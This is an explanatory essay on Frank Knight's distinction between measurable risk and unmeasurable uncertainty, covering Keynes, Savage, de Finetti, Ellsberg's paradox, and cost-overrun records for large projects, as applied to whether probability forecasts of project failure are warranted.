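# Risk and Knightian uncertainty: when a probability forecast of project failure is unwarranted

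## What did Frank Knight mean by risk and uncertainty?

Knightian uncertainty is a situation in which people can name the possible outcomes but have no sound basis for measuring their chances. In a situation of risk, the chances come from calculation or from a record of similar cases. Frank H. Knight (1885–1972), an American economist, drew this distinction in a 1921 book about the origin of business profits, and economists have disagreed ever since about what he meant and whether he was right. The disagreement matters in practice to anyone who estimates the probability that a large one-off project will fail, such as a 20% chance that a ministry will abandon its new computer system or a 5% chance that a dam will fail within ten years. Such a probability is warranted if its basis gives good reason to expect it to be accurate enough for the decision at hand. Knight's argument is about where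 such a basis can come from and when none exists.

### Frequencies, credences and failed projects

The word "probability" can mean a frequency or a credence. A frequency is the share of cases in a group in which something happens. A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a number between 0 and 1. Neither is obviously a property of the single project being forecast. Forecasters usually base their credence about a single project on a base rate, the share of similar past cases in which the event happened. If hospitals canceled 30 of 120 past computer projects, the base rate is 25%, and a forecaster might adopt 0.25 as a credence that the next one will be canceled. The 120 projects are the reference class, the group of past cases with which the new case is compared. It is hard to judge whether they resemble the new project closely enough.

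Credences can be checked, but only across many forecasts. Suppose a forecaster gives each of 200 projects a 30% chance of finishing late. If about 60 of them finish late, the forecaster is calibrated at that level, because the forecast matches the observed frequency. If 110 finish late, the observed frequency is 55% and the forecasts were too low. A single project reveals very little about calibration, because a 30% chance of finishing late is compatible with either outcome.

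Project failure can also mean several things: a large cost overrun, a long delay, a shortfall in benefits (the system works but few people use it), a cancellation, or an accident in what was built. One can happen without the others. A tunnel can open four years late at twice its planned cost and then carry more traffic than its planners promised, and a bridge can open on time and within budget and later collapse. A base rate for overruns therefore can't be used to estimate the probability of a collapse.

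### A puzzle about profit

According to Econlib's *Frank Hyneman Knight*, Knight was one of the founders of the Chicago school of economics, whose leading members were later Milton Friedman and George Stigler, and he made his name with a book that grew out of his doctoral dissertation. In it, he asked why competition does not eliminate profit. In the theory of perfect competition, rivals bid the price of a product down until it just covers the cost of making it, including wages for the owner's work and interest on the owner's capital. Profit in the strict sense is whatever remains after those costs, so in theory there should be none.

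Knight's (1921) explanation of profit in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* depends on timing. An entrepreneur hires labor and buys materials now, at fixed prices, and sells the product later for whatever it will fetch. If everybody could foresee the selling price, competitors would bid up the price of labor and materials until no profit was left. Change alone would not restore the profit, since people can foresee changes that follow known laws. Unpredictable events would not restore it either, as long as people knew their probabilities.

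Knight's example is the bursting of champagne bottles, which he took from the economist von Mangoldt. No producer can tell which bottles will burst, but the share that bursts is nearly constant, and every producer knows it. The size of that share hardly matters, because producers pass the loss on to customers in the price of champagne, as they do the cost of glass and labor.

A person who owns one building cannot spread the loss in this way, but an insurer can by grouping many buildings, which Knight calls consolidation. An insurer that covers 100,000 buildings, each worth $300,000 and each with a 1-in-500 chance of burning down in a given year, expects 200 fires a year. If the fires are independent of one another, the standard deviation of the yearly total is the square root of 100,000 × 0.002 × 0.998, or about 14, so in roughly nineteen years out of twenty there will be between 172 and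 228 fires. The standard deviation as a share of the expected number of fires is about one divided by the square root of that number, which is 7% with 200 expected fires and 100% with one. A premium of $600 per building, plus something for administration and a reserve, replaces each owner's risk of a ruinous $300,000 loss with a fixed cost.

Grouping makes losses predictable only if they are reasonably independent and someone knows the rate of loss. Independence can fail because, as Knight points out, fires spread from one building to the next. Grouping reduces the scatter around the true rate but does not correct a mistaken estimate of it, so an insurer who assumes a rate of 1 in 500 when the true rate is 1 in 250 becomes more certain to lose money as the pool grows.

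Knight therefore concludes that a measurable chance introduces no real uncertainty into business once business has organized itself to pool it. The chance becomes a cost like any other, which does not produce profit. Profit comes from the part of the future that nobody can measure, and so nobody can pool or price correctly in advance. Entrepreneurs commit money on their own judgment of that part. They keep the difference between selling price and cost when the judgment turns out well, and bear the loss when it turns out badly.

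Fiorito and McCann (2024), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Entrepreneurial Profit*, trace much of Knight's idea to Fred M. Taylor, a Michigan economist whose textbook Knight praised as the best discussion of the matter. In his 1911 edition, Taylor compared the breakage of bottles in a brewery with the chance that temperance legislation would destroy the brewery. The brewer can cover the breakage with a slightly larger outlay, but has no fund to cover the loss from legislation unless brewers insure one another. Taylor's example is closer than the champagne example to the way large projects fail, because the threat to the brewer is a decision that other people have yet to make.

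### Die, fire, factory

Knight's argument about profit rests on a theory of how people arrive at probabilities. He sorts probability judgments into three types based on the similarity of the cases a person groups together.

An *a priori* probability comes from calculation. Anyone who knows that a die is perfect can calculate that the chance of a six is one in six, and Knight thinks it would be ridiculous to throw it a few hundred thousand times to find out. The throws are identical except for factors that are truly indeterminate. Such probabilities are found in games of chance, but Knight says they practically never occur in business.

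A *statistical* probability comes from counting. Nobody can deduce from first principles what share of a town's buildings will burn, so insurers tabulate how many have burned in the past. Because buildings differ in their risk of fire, actuaries keep dividing their classes into smaller ones, and they also adjust the rate for the particular building. Careless grouping can mislead, as in a textbook case that Knight repeats. American soldiers in the Philippines had a lower death rate than the population of the United States, but this did not show that the Philippines were healthier, because the general population includes infants and old people. Perfect grouping is impossible and would in a sense defeat its purpose. Knight reasons that if people were exactly alike and in exactly the same circumstances, they would all die at once, and there would be no probability left to measure.

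Knight defines the remaining type, an *estimate*, by the absence of any valid basis for classifying instances. His example is a manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge his works. The manufacturer measures and calculates what he can, but ends up with a judgment about how the venture will turn out. He cannot calculate the probability that this judgment is wrong, as he could with the die. He also cannot get it by counting past cases, as with the fires, because the decision is so nearly unique that there are too few similar ones to tabulate.

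Knight argues that the manufacturer makes two separate judgments. He estimates the outcome, and he estimates how far to trust that estimate. The second estimate looks like a probability, such as 7 in 10, but unlike an insurer's fraction it is not based on tabulated cases. Knight considers it "meaningless and fatally misleading" to speak of an objective probability that the judgment is correct.

Knight does not attach the words "risk" and "uncertainty" to these types until the following chapter. He uses "risk" when people know how outcomes are distributed in a group of cases, either by calculation or from statistics, and "uncertainty" when they do not. He says they generally lack this knowledge because the situation is highly unique, which makes it impossible to form a group of cases. The dividing line therefore falls between statistics and estimates, so the die and the fire both count as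 risk.

Knight uses insurance to show how the line between risk and uncertainty blurs in practice. Life insurance is closest to the roll of a die, since two healthy people of the same age, occupation and habits have very nearly equal chances of dying within the year. Fire insurers need thousands of classes and a good deal of judgment. Sickness and accident risks are harder still to assess, because there is no objective way to describe and classify the cases. At the far end, underwriters at Lloyd's of London would insure merchants against the postponement of a royal coronation, or guarantee the weather in a place with no weather records, on what Knight calls "almost pure guesswork".

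Business decisions can't be insured, partly for reasons unrelated to calculating the odds. An outside company can't inspect most of what makes a manufacturer's judgment good or bad, because it is in the manufacturer's own mind. Insurance against a loss also makes the insured person less careful to avoid it, which insurers call moral hazard, so a policy against bad decisions would weaken the motive to make good ones.

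### What Knight conceded

Textbook summaries tend to stop at the clean division. Knight did not, and his qualifications take up a good part of both chapters.

Knight held that the types shade into one another. He saw "all gradations" between a homogeneous group of fire hazards and a wholly unique act of judgment, and he doubted that anyone meets either extreme in a pure state. He remarked that even calling an event possible implies that such things have happened before, and "such things" already form a class of some sort.

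It follows that a person can always find a class by reading similarity loosely enough. For example, one could ask what share of factory extensions succeed. Knight grants that the question "might or might not be *entirely* meaningless", but he finds it hard to imagine anyone staking money on the answer, and thinks the manufacturer would give far more weight to his sense of his own judgment. This is the weakest step in the argument, because managers' preference for their own judgment does not establish that a tabulation would serve them worse. Knight had no statistics of factory extensions with which to test the point.

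Knight also stressed that people do put probabilities on their estimates and act on them, and he conceded that they may have grounds for doing so. One can group a single person's decisions about all sorts of things, rather than different people's decisions about factories, and see how often that person is right. Knight thought that an astounding number of business decisions rest on such assessments of people, and that good judgment is the main thing that makes a person useful in business. He doubted that the assessment could take definite statistical form, because the pattern in a person's decisions shows only after the fact and a working life is too short to supply many cases. A calibration record of the kind described earlier tabulates how often one person's judgments are right, so his doubt can now be tested in a way it could not be in 1921.

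Knight's broadest concession is that when a person faces one decision and treats it as isolated, it makes no difference to conduct whether the chance is measurable. Someone who must bet once on a red or black ball, and knows only that the urn holds both colors, has to act as though the chances were even, just like someone who has counted equal numbers of each. Measurability matters when there are many decisions whose results can offset one another, or when one person has to justify the figure to another who will lend, insure or pay based on it.

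Knight immediately qualifies this too. He thinks few sensible people treat any decision as absolutely isolated, except one that puts their whole fortune or their life at stake. Uniqueness is also no obstacle if the odds are known. A gambler who places a hundred bets in a hundred different games does as well as one who places them all in one game, because the expected number of wins is the sum of the separate probabilities. A transport ministry with a hundred dissimilar projects could budget for failures in the same way if it had a sound probability for each. But it lacks a basis for those probabilities, and the differences between the projects matter only because they make such a basis hard to find.

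Insurers can sometimes cover their losses even without a basis for calculating a probability. Knight observes that competent, cautious underwriters at Lloyd's do so on the oddest contingencies, because gains on one venture offset losses on another, unrelated one. He infers that the exercise of judgment is itself a kind of common element among these ventures, and that even true uncertainties show some regularity when many are grouped together.

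### Keynes and the umbrella

In the same year, John Maynard Keynes published a more radical view and used the same underwriters to argue for it. In *The Measurement of Probabilities*, the third chapter of his *A Treatise on Probability*, Keynes (1921) treats probability as the degree of belief that a given body of evidence makes rational. He argues that this degree often has no numerical value. A walker caught in a thunderstorm is less likely to get home alive than before it broke, but not by any definite amount, unless the walker knows the statistics of lightning deaths. Sometimes one probability cannot even be ranked as higher than, lower than, or equal to another. If the barometer is high but the clouds are black, Keynes sees no rational ground for calling rain more likely than not, less likely, or equally likely, and he advises the walker to decide on a whim whether to take an umbrella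 and not waste time debating it.

The fact that Lloyd's quotes a price on nearly anything does not prove Knight wrong. On August 23, 1912, it quoted 60% to insure against the election of Woodrow Wilson as president of the United States, 30% against that of Taft and 20% against that of Roosevelt. These prices add up to 110%, so a broker who sold equal amounts of each policy would collect 110 and pay out 100 whoever won. To make that profit, the broker needs buyers at those prices, but the prices need not match the candidates' chances or anyone's considered opinion of them. Knight took the solvency of Lloyd's as a sign that judgments can be pooled, whereas Keynes took it to show that an underwriter can prosper on partly arbitrary numbers. The two observations are compatible, and together they mean that a quoted price is poor evidence that anyone has measured the chance.

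Keynes found a still better example in the law courts. In *Chaplin v. Hicks* (1911), a woman had been voted one of 50 finalists in a newspaper beauty contest. One man was to choose 12 winners from the finalists, but she was not given a fair opportunity to attend his selection and sued for the value of her lost chance. The defense objected that her chance was incalculable because the choice depended on the man's personal taste. One of the appeal judges reasoned that 12 prizes among 50 women made an average chance of about one in four. But she had headed the poll in her district, and not all the finalists had, so her chance was plainly better than that of some of the others, by an amount nobody could state. The judge could give a figure only by leaving out her poll result, and Keynes commented that the court did rough justice by ignoring part of the evidence.

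Sixteen years later, Keynes gave the idea its best-known form in *The General Theory of Employment* (1937). His examples of uncertain knowledge are the prospect of a European war, the price of copper or the rate of interest twenty years ahead, and the obsolescence of an invention. He argues that there is no scientific basis for calculating a probability in these cases: "We simply do not know." Roulette is not uncertain in this sense, life expectancy is only slightly uncertain, and the weather is moderately so. Keynes says that people, who have to act anyway, treat the present as a better guide to the future than experience warrants, assume that current prices correctly sum up future prospects, and copy each other. The resulting conventions seem solid but can collapse without warning.

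Knight and Keynes agree that most business decisions are made without measured probabilities, which Knight attributes to the lack of a group of similar cases. Keynes attributes it to the lack of a relation between evidence and conclusion strong enough to fix a number, and he considers a group of similar cases only one way of supplying that relation. Runde (2021), in *Probability, risk and uncertainty*, adds that Keynes also asked how much evidence stands behind a probability, which he called its weight, and that this resembles Knight's distinction between an estimate and the confidence placed in it. Contrary to the usual view, Keynes held that knowledge is generally uncertain, in varying degrees, and that quantifiable risk is the special case, according to Dow (2019) in *Risk and uncertainty*.

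### When the list of outcomes is incomplete

Under radical uncertainty, some of the outcomes that matter cannot be listed in advance. In the earlier examples they could be, since the factory extension either pays or does not, and the legislature either bans beer or does not. Runde cites Brexit and COVID-19 as reminders that people usually cannot list all the contingencies that might affect the consequences of their actions.

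The difference matters to a forecaster because the probabilities of exclusive outcomes should add up to 1 only if the list is complete. If the list omits a possible outcome and the forecaster still makes the probabilities add up to 1, the omitted outcome gets a probability of zero and at least one listed outcome gets too high a probability. Adding "something else" completes the list, but the forecaster can't estimate its probability by counting past cases of something no one has thought of. A builder who wonders whether the next government will cancel a railway faces Knightian uncertainty, but if the railway is eventually stopped by something nobody had listed as a danger, the uncertainty was radical.

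Later writers often treat not knowing an outcome's probability as the same thing as not knowing which outcomes are possible, and the original texts give them some excuse. The policy note *Radical uncertainty* from SUERF, a European forum on money and finance, traces its subject to Keynes's 1937 passage, although his example of the price of copper in twenty years is an outcome anyone can name. Knight mentions, almost as an afterthought, occurrences "so revolutionary and unexpected" that one can hardly call them errors of judgment. He does not develop the point, and his theory of profit does not depend on it.

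### Rival readings of Knight

For several decades, economists took Knight to mean that people can assign probabilities under risk but not under uncertainty. This reading made him easy to dismiss, because if a probability is just a person's degree of belief, anyone can assign one to anything, and uncertainty in this sense disappears. In *Knight on Risk and Uncertainty*, LeRoy and Singell (1987) replied that Knight never denied that people hold such probabilities. They argue that by uncertainty he meant situations in which insurance markets collapse because of moral hazard or adverse selection, the tendency of people who are most likely to suffer a loss to be the most eager to buy insurance.

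They are clearly right about the first point, given how much Knight made of the manufacturer's estimate of his own reliability. The second fits his pages on moral hazard but is hard to reconcile with other things he wrote. *The Geneva Risk and Insurance Review* (2010) quotes his remark that practical difficulties may prevent insurance "even where the risk is determinate", so a chance can be measured and still be uninsurable. Conversely, insurers covered the coronation's postponement without having measured its chance. If both combinations exist, lack of insurance cannot be what makes a chance unmeasurable.

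Langlois and Cosgel (1993), in *Frank Knight on Risk, Uncertainty, and the Firm*, reject both readings. They think Knight was concerned with how people sort the future into possible outcomes before assigning any probabilities. Buyers and sellers of fire insurance agree on what it means for a house to burn down. Even in the standard economic model of the used-car market, where sellers know more than buyers, everybody agrees on what a bad car is. Langlois and Cosgel argue that such shared categories are missing under Knight's uncertainty, which brings his idea close to radical uncertainty. Knight's statement that perfect competition requires people to know all the alternative possibilities, as well as the probability of each, gives their reading some support. But much of their case rests on his phrase about having no basis for "classifying instances", and in the factory example the instances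 are decisions to enlarge the works. The manufacturer can imagine success and failure but has no set of comparable decisions to count.

Scholars still disagree about what Knight meant. Runde (1998), in *Clarifying Frank Knight's Discussion of the Meaning of Risk and Uncertainty*, finds an elementary confusion in Knight's own formulation. Townsend, Hunt and Rady (2024), in *Chance, probability, and uncertainty at the edge of human reasoning*, see a single theory that joins real indeterminacy in the world to partial knowledge and subjective belief. They warn against treating "unmeasurable" as Knight's account of what uncertainty essentially is. Knight may also have used "uncertainty" in two senses, one for outcomes that nobody can insure and a wider one for all cases where people act on personal expectations.

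In a parenthesis in his eighth chapter, Knight writes that the typical business risk is uninsurable "because unmeasurable and this because unclassifiable". The rival readings of Knight each emphasize one of these three properties. For someone deciding whether to believe a forecast, the property to examine is whether the risk can be measured, and whether it can be insured is an unreliable guide to that. An insurer may refuse to cover cost overruns on a new hospital, however good the record of past overruns is, because the contractor would then stop watching costs. Another insurer may quote a premium on an event for which no record exists.

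## Can every event be given a probability anyway?

The main objection to Knight is that people can give a probability to any event they can bet on, just as an insurer can quote a premium on an event with no past record. If people can do this for every event, nothing remains for the word "uncertainty" to describe. The British philosopher Frank Ramsey and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti worked out this view in the 1920s and 1930s. The American statistician Savage (1972) gave it its standard form in *The Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954. Runde considers the rise of this view the chief reason mainstream economists lost sight of Knight's distinction from the 1960s onwards.

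### Two tickets for a dollar

Ramsey and de Finetti took probability to be credence, and measured a person's credence by the odds at which they would bet. Suppose a project counts as failed if a ministry cancels it, and a ticket pays $1 if the project fails and nothing otherwise. If an official is equally willing to buy or sell this ticket at 30 cents, her credence in failure is 0.3.

Suppose she pays 60 cents for a ticket on "the project fails" and another 60 cents for a ticket on "it does not". Exactly one of them will pay $1, so she spends $1.20 to get $1 back and loses 20 cents whatever happens. If she instead prices each ticket at 30 cents, a trader can buy both from her for 60 cents, and she will owe him $1, a sure loss of 40 cents. She is protected from a sure loss in both directions only if her two prices add up to $1.

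By the same reasoning, her credence that one of two exclusive outcomes will happen must equal the sum of her credences in each. Suppose she would sell a ticket on "canceled" for 20 cents and one on "finished late" for 30 cents, but would pay 60 cents for a single ticket that pays in either case. A trader who makes all three deals pays her 50 cents and collects 60. The payouts offset each other, so she loses 10 cents whatever happens. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book. The Lloyd's prices for the 1912 presidential election formed one, because they added up to more than 100%.

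The argument proves only that credences must be consistent with one another, not that they match the world. Prices of 5 cents and 95 cents add up to $1, but so do prices of 90 cents and 10 cents. Suppose an official has a credence of 0.05 in the cancellation of each of the 120 hospital computer projects from the earlier example, and sells a ticket on each for 5 cents. She takes in $6 and pays out $30, because the hospitals canceled 30 of the projects. Her credences were far too low, but because they were consistent, no trader could have been certain of beating her before the outcomes were in.

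Savage calls his theory "a code of consistency for the person applying it" and contrasts it with a system of predictions about the world. Someone who finds that two of their opinions are inconsistent can't use the theory to decide which to abandon. In Savage's example, a person thinks that all 32 sequences of five coin tosses are equally likely, but also that four or five heads in five tosses is more likely than heads on both of the first two. The first opinion implies a probability of 6/32 for four or five heads and 8/32 for heads on both of the first two tosses, so it contradicts the second.

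De Finetti pointed out that consistency still has a practical use, because it lets people calculate a probability that is hard to judge by using others that are easier to judge. An official may have no idea how likely a cancellation is, but may put the chance that the contractor goes bankrupt at 10%, the chance of cancellation after a bankruptcy at 50%, and the chance of cancellation otherwise at 10%. To be consistent, she must then put the overall chance of cancellation at 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 14%, though this figure is no more reliable than the three estimates used to calculate it.

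The argument also has a gap. As the computer scientist Aaronson (2013) observes in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, it assumes that a rational person will accept at least one side of any bet, which many commentators doubt. An official who knows little about a project might pay no more than 10 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the project fails, and sell it for no less than 30. Selling it at 30 cents amounts to buying the opposite ticket at 70, so the most she would spend on the pair is 80 cents, for a certain return of $1. Nobody can trap her in a sure loss, even though she has a range of probabilities instead of a single one. Insurers can protect themselves in the same way. A broker who charges 60% for cover against Wilson's election need not offer to buy the same cover at 60%.

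### From choices to probabilities

A ministry must decide whether to build a computer system even if it refuses to bet on the project's success. Savage therefore starts from choices in general. This also avoids a technical problem with money bets, which measure credence accurately only if the stakes are tiny or if an extra dollar is worth the same to a person however many she already has.

In one of his examples, a man has five good eggs in a bowl and must decide what to do with a sixth, which may be rotten. He can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away. Whether the egg is good or rotten is a state of the world, each option is an act, and each act has a consequence in each state. Breaking the egg into the bowl gives a six-egg omelet if it is good and ruins the other five if it is rotten. Using the saucer protects the five but leaves him a saucer to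 wash. If he would mind losing the omelet and still breaks the egg into the bowl, he evidently thinks it is unlikely to be rotten.

To derive numbers from such choices, Savage lays down seven postulates about preferences. One requires people to be able to rank all acts. Another, which economists usually call the sure-thing principle, requires people choosing between two acts to ignore any state in which both have the same consequence. A further postulate assumes they can divide the world into events as improbable as they like, for instance by tossing a coin many times.

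An observer can then measure a person's credence by comparison. Suppose she would rather stake a prize on the project's failure than on drawing a marked ball from an urn in which 20 of the 100 balls are marked, but prefers the urn once 40 are marked. Her credence in failure lies between 0.2 and 0.4, and further comparisons narrow it down. Savage proved that anyone who satisfies the postulates chooses as though she gave every event a probability and every consequence a utility (a number for how desirable it is), then picked the act with the highest expected utility.

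SUERF describes how this approach displaced Knight's. Economists in the 1940s modeled it on their theory of how consumers choose among goods, and they took its postulates to define rationality. In the 1960s Milton Friedman, who had worked with Savage, wrote that he had left out Knight's distinction because he did not believe it was valid. He argued that people can be treated "as if they assigned numerical probabilities to every conceivable event".

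This argument has considerable force. Suppose a ministry pays $4 million for insurance that will pay $20 million if its main contractor goes bankrupt. Provided it values money in proportion to the amount, it has acted as though the chance of bankruptcy were at least 20%. Saying that the chance is unknown does not change that, and writing the 20% down at least lets colleagues dispute it. But the purchase implies the same figure whether the ministry's staff studied the accounts of 500 contractors or followed a hunch, and Knight was interested in that difference.

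Friedman also used Savage's postulates, which set out how a consistent person would choose, to describe how people actually choose. People who break the postulates may simply be making mistakes, but their choices can still refute his claim that people can be treated *as if* they had probabilities for everything.

### Ninety balls in an urn

*Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961) describes choices that do so. An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in an undisclosed proportion. A person draws one ball, and the bets pay as follows.

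| Bet | Red ball | Black ball | Yellow ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| Black | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| Red or yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| Black or yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Most people choose red over black, since they know that 30 balls are red and there may be no black ones. Most people also choose "black or yellow" over "red or yellow", since they know that 60 balls are black or yellow.

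No set of credences fits both choices. The credence in red is one third, so preferring red to black implies a credence in black below one third. "Black or yellow" has a probability of two thirds, so preferring it to "red or yellow" implies a credence in yellow below one third. But the credences in black and yellow must add up to two thirds, which is impossible if both are below one third.

The usual choices break the sure-thing principle. If a yellow ball is drawn, the bets on red and on black both pay nothing, and the bets on "red or yellow" and "black or yellow" both pay $100, so yellow should not affect either decision. Without yellow, both decisions are between red and black, yet most people choose red in the first and black in the second.

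Ellsberg concluded that nobody can infer meaningful probabilities from such choices, even roughly, and that many reasonable people do not wish to conform to the postulates. He also found the behavior deliberate and orderly enough for a simple decision rule to describe it. According to Runde, Ellsberg had started from Knight's book and only later discovered Keynes's *Treatise*, and both books mention a two-urn version of the puzzle.

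Friedman's claim therefore fails as a general description of behavior, but it is harder to settle whether the usual choices are irrational. Someone who holds the bets on black and on "red or yellow" is certain to win $100, because every ball pays on exactly one of them. The bets on red and on "black or yellow" together also guarantee $100. If she pays $1 to exchange black for red and another $1 to exchange "red or yellow" for "black or yellow", she has spent $2 to replace one certain $100 with another. Ellsberg's defenders can answer that she would notice this and refuse if someone offered her both exchanges at once. Her preferences cost her money only if she values each bet without regard to the others she holds. The urn shows that reasonable people treat a known proportion of one third differently from an unknown proportion, but not that they end up better off.

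### Small worlds

Savage recognized another kind of limit on his theory. Taken literally, it requires a person to consider every policy she could follow for the rest of her life, in every possible state of the world, and to choose one now. He called this the "Look before you leap" principle and thought it "utterly ridiculous" when carried to its logical extreme, because no human being could plan even a picnic that way. Probability Management's *The Axiomatic Fallacy Fallacy* (2020), an essay by his son, takes the remark to mean that the approach yields optimal choices only in what Savage called small worlds.

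In a small world, a person attends to a few distinctions, such as whether the egg is rotten, and ignores the rest. Savage thought that people have to simplify to decide anything, and that they largely agree in practice on how to do it, so he was not retracting his theory. But he could not state general rules for choosing a small world, and considered the choice a matter of judgment and experience.

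He also found that choices in a small world can satisfy all the postulates and still yield the wrong credence. Suppose an observer infers the probability of an event B from a person's choices among bets for a prize. The probability he infers is

Q(B) = P(B) × (value of the prize if B happens) ÷ (average value of the prize),

where P(B) is the person's actual credence. The two probabilities agree only if the prize is worth the same to her whether or not B happens. Take a landowner whose credence that a ministry will cancel a railway is 20%, and let the prize be a plot beside the planned station, worth $30,000 if the ministry cancels and $120,000 if the trains run. The average value is 0.2 × $30,000 + 0.8 × $120,000, or $102,000. The inferred probability is therefore $6,000 ÷ $102,000, or about 6%.

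Savage thought people were unlikely to be misled in this way, but he admitted that he had no workable test for it and called that "ground for caution". He gave a lottery as an example of a safe case, because the numbers drawn affect a person's life only through the prize. A large project is a less safe case for the people who know most about it, because their incomes and careers may depend on its outcome.

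In *Radical Uncertainty*, which quotes the picnic passage, John Kay and Mervyn King argue that nobody could have given odds on the wheel's invention before it existed, because anyone able to describe it well enough to bet on it would already have invented it. As a reply to Friedman, this is weaker than it looks, because he spoke only of conceivable events and the wheel was not yet conceivable. But it does show that the list of conceivable events has gaps that consistency cannot fill. Ordinary learning from evidence does not fill them either, because in Savage's theory a possibility that starts with zero probability stays there whatever the evidence.

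The wheel is an example of radical uncertainty, which many project forecasts do not directly involve. Anyone can describe the cancellation of a computer system in advance, even if nobody can list everything that might cause it. The argument does not settle whether a credence about such an event can have a sound basis.

### Is the difference only one of degree?

Some writers accept that credences differ in quality but deny that this divides events into two classes. The forum post *Risk and uncertainty: A false dichotomy?* argues that a strict division would require either probabilities that people know for certain or events about which they know nothing, and that neither exists. A die may be worn or loaded, so even the one-in-six chance of rolling a given number is open to some doubt. Even if a new virus is unlike any before it, we know it is more likely to kill under a million people than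 over a trillion, since a trillion is more than the population of the Earth.

The post draws heavily on Dominic Roser, who argues against throwing away poorly supported probabilities. He compares doing so to a visually impaired pilot closing her eyes because her sight is bad. He also describes a choice between two urns of lottery tickets, one in which half the tickets win and one in which the share is unknown. Many people choose the first, which fits a rule of avoiding unknown chances. But following that rule would also mean choosing an urn in which only 1% of the tickets win over the unknown one, which is much harder to accept.

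These examples make a good case for using weak evidence, but they do not show that it supports a single number. A person can prefer the unknown urn to the 1% urn just by thinking that more than 1% of the unknown urn's tickets are probably winners. Likewise, ruling out a trillion deaths leaves a very wide range of possible death tolls.

When there is no evidence, the post suggests an uninformative prior, a starting set of probabilities meant to express ignorance. This usually means treating all the possibilities as equally likely, but the result then depends on how one counts them. Savage gives the example of an urn with two balls, which may be both white, both black, or one of each. The probability of one of each is 1/3 if the three mixtures are equally likely, but 1/2 if the four orders in which the balls could come out are equally likely. Similarly, a project's chance of cancellation is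 1/2 if the possibilities are "canceled or not" and 1/3 if they are "canceled, late or on time", though the forecaster has learned nothing new about the project. Roser rejects the equal-chances rule for this reason.

The view that risk and uncertainty differ only in degree is right that there is no sharp boundary between them, and complete ignorance about a chance is probably rare. But Knight had already said that his types shade into one another. Dropping the strict division therefore leaves intact what he cared about, which is how well the evidence supports a number.

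Savage saw this difference too, and regretted that his theory could not express it. He noted that people feel "sure" of some of their probabilities and "unsure" of others, and give up the unsure ones when the two conflict. A person may have a credence of one half in heads because she has tossed a coin thousands of times, or because she knows it is a trick coin that always lands the same way, but not which way. One more toss will barely change her credence for the well-tested coin, but it will show her which way the trick coin always lands.

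A forecaster who is unsure of a probability can assign probabilities to its possible values, but on a single bet she will act exactly like someone who is sure of their average. If she thinks the chance of cancellation is equally likely to be 10% or 50%, she will bet as if it were 30%. Savage rejected this remedy for that reason, which he credited to Max Woodbury, and because probabilities of probabilities seemed to require another layer, and so on without end.

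Evidence makes an unsure credence surer, and here the subjective theory comes close to Knight. As Aaronson stresses, consistent people can start from different opinions, and the rules of probability determine only how they should revise those opinions as evidence arrives. Suppose two analysts give the cancellation of a hospital computer project credences of 10% and 50%, and each gives that initial opinion as much weight as ten past projects. If they see one project canceled, they move to 18% and 55%. If they instead see a record of 120 projects with 30 cancellations, they move to 24% and 27%, a difference too small to matter for most purposes.

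De Finetti showed that to learn from a record in this way, people must regard the cases as interchangeable, meaning that the order of the cancellations and completions makes no difference to them. This is close to Knight's requirement of a group of similar cases. Knight thought a chance could not be measured at all without such a group, whereas in the subjective theory the condition is needed for the same record to draw together people with different starting opinions. An analyst who thinks the next project is unlike the other 120 has no reason to move to 24%, and the theory gives no basis for saying she is wrong to think so.

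Aaronson calls uncertainty Knightian when there is no agreed way to quantify it. Almost any reasonable person will give a probability of one half that the last digit of the Dow Jones average will be even three weeks from now, but nobody can expect such agreement about contact with extraterrestrials within 500 years. Agreement is useful evidence that a probability is well supported, though a whole planning department can agree on 5% and be wrong. Aaronson's example of a software bug is more telling. If the bug appears only when a random number generator returns 3456, the programmer can calculate how rarely it will appear. If it appears only when a user types 3456, she cannot, because that may be the one input the user cares about. She could still assign it a probability of 1 in 10,000 and have consistent credences.

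How much evidence a probability needs depends on the decision. Suppose insurance that pays $20 million if a ministry cancels a project costs $2 million. On average, it pays for itself if the chance of cancellation is above 10%. An official whose evidence places the chance only somewhere between 15% and 40% has good reason to think the insurance is worth its price. If the price rises to $5 million, the chance has to be above 25%, and her evidence no longer shows whether the insurance is worth buying. She can still state a probability of 27%, and as long as she gives 73% to the opposite outcome, no trader can use those probabilities to construct a set of bets that guarantees her a loss. But the 27% would be warranted only if she had evidence about which side of 25% the chance lies on.

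## How often do projects fail, and can the worst failures be measured?

The record of finished projects is the obvious place to look for evidence of whether a project's chance of failure is above or below 25%. Bent Flyvbjerg, a professor of project management at Oxford, and his co-workers have compiled the largest such records by comparing projects' actual costs with planners' estimates. Forecasters can use these records to learn how often projects overrun by a given amount, provided they agree on which budget to use and which projects to count. Learning how large the worst overruns will be is much harder.

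### Which budget, which projects?

*Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun* (Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues, 2018) reports that 86% of large transport projects cost more than planned, with an average overrun of 28%. *The Cost-Benefit Fallacy* (Flyvbjerg and Bester, 2021) covers 2,062 public investments in 104 countries and reports average overruns ranging from 24% for roads to 85% for dams. Benefits often fell short too, and new railways carried on average 34% fewer passengers than forecast. *Why do large projects go over budget?*, in strategy+business, describes a still larger database in which 91.5% of projects finished over budget, late or both, a figure that is so high partly because it counts delays as well as cost overruns.

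Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui dispute the claim that nine out of ten transport projects overrun. One of their objections is to the baseline, the budget against which researchers measure the final cost. Flyvbjerg uses the budget at approval, while they prefer the contract price. Suppose a ministry approves a tunnel at $100 million, later signs the construction contract at $140 million, and ends up paying $150 million. The overrun is 50% against the budget at approval and 7% against the contract price.

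Flyvbjerg and colleagues reply that the right baseline depends on the question. Comparing the final cost with the approval budget shows whether the people who decided to build knew what they were committing to, while comparing it with the contract budget shows how well the contractor kept to the price. This is a good answer, but it means that "a 60% chance of going over budget" is not a definite forecast until someone specifies which budget.

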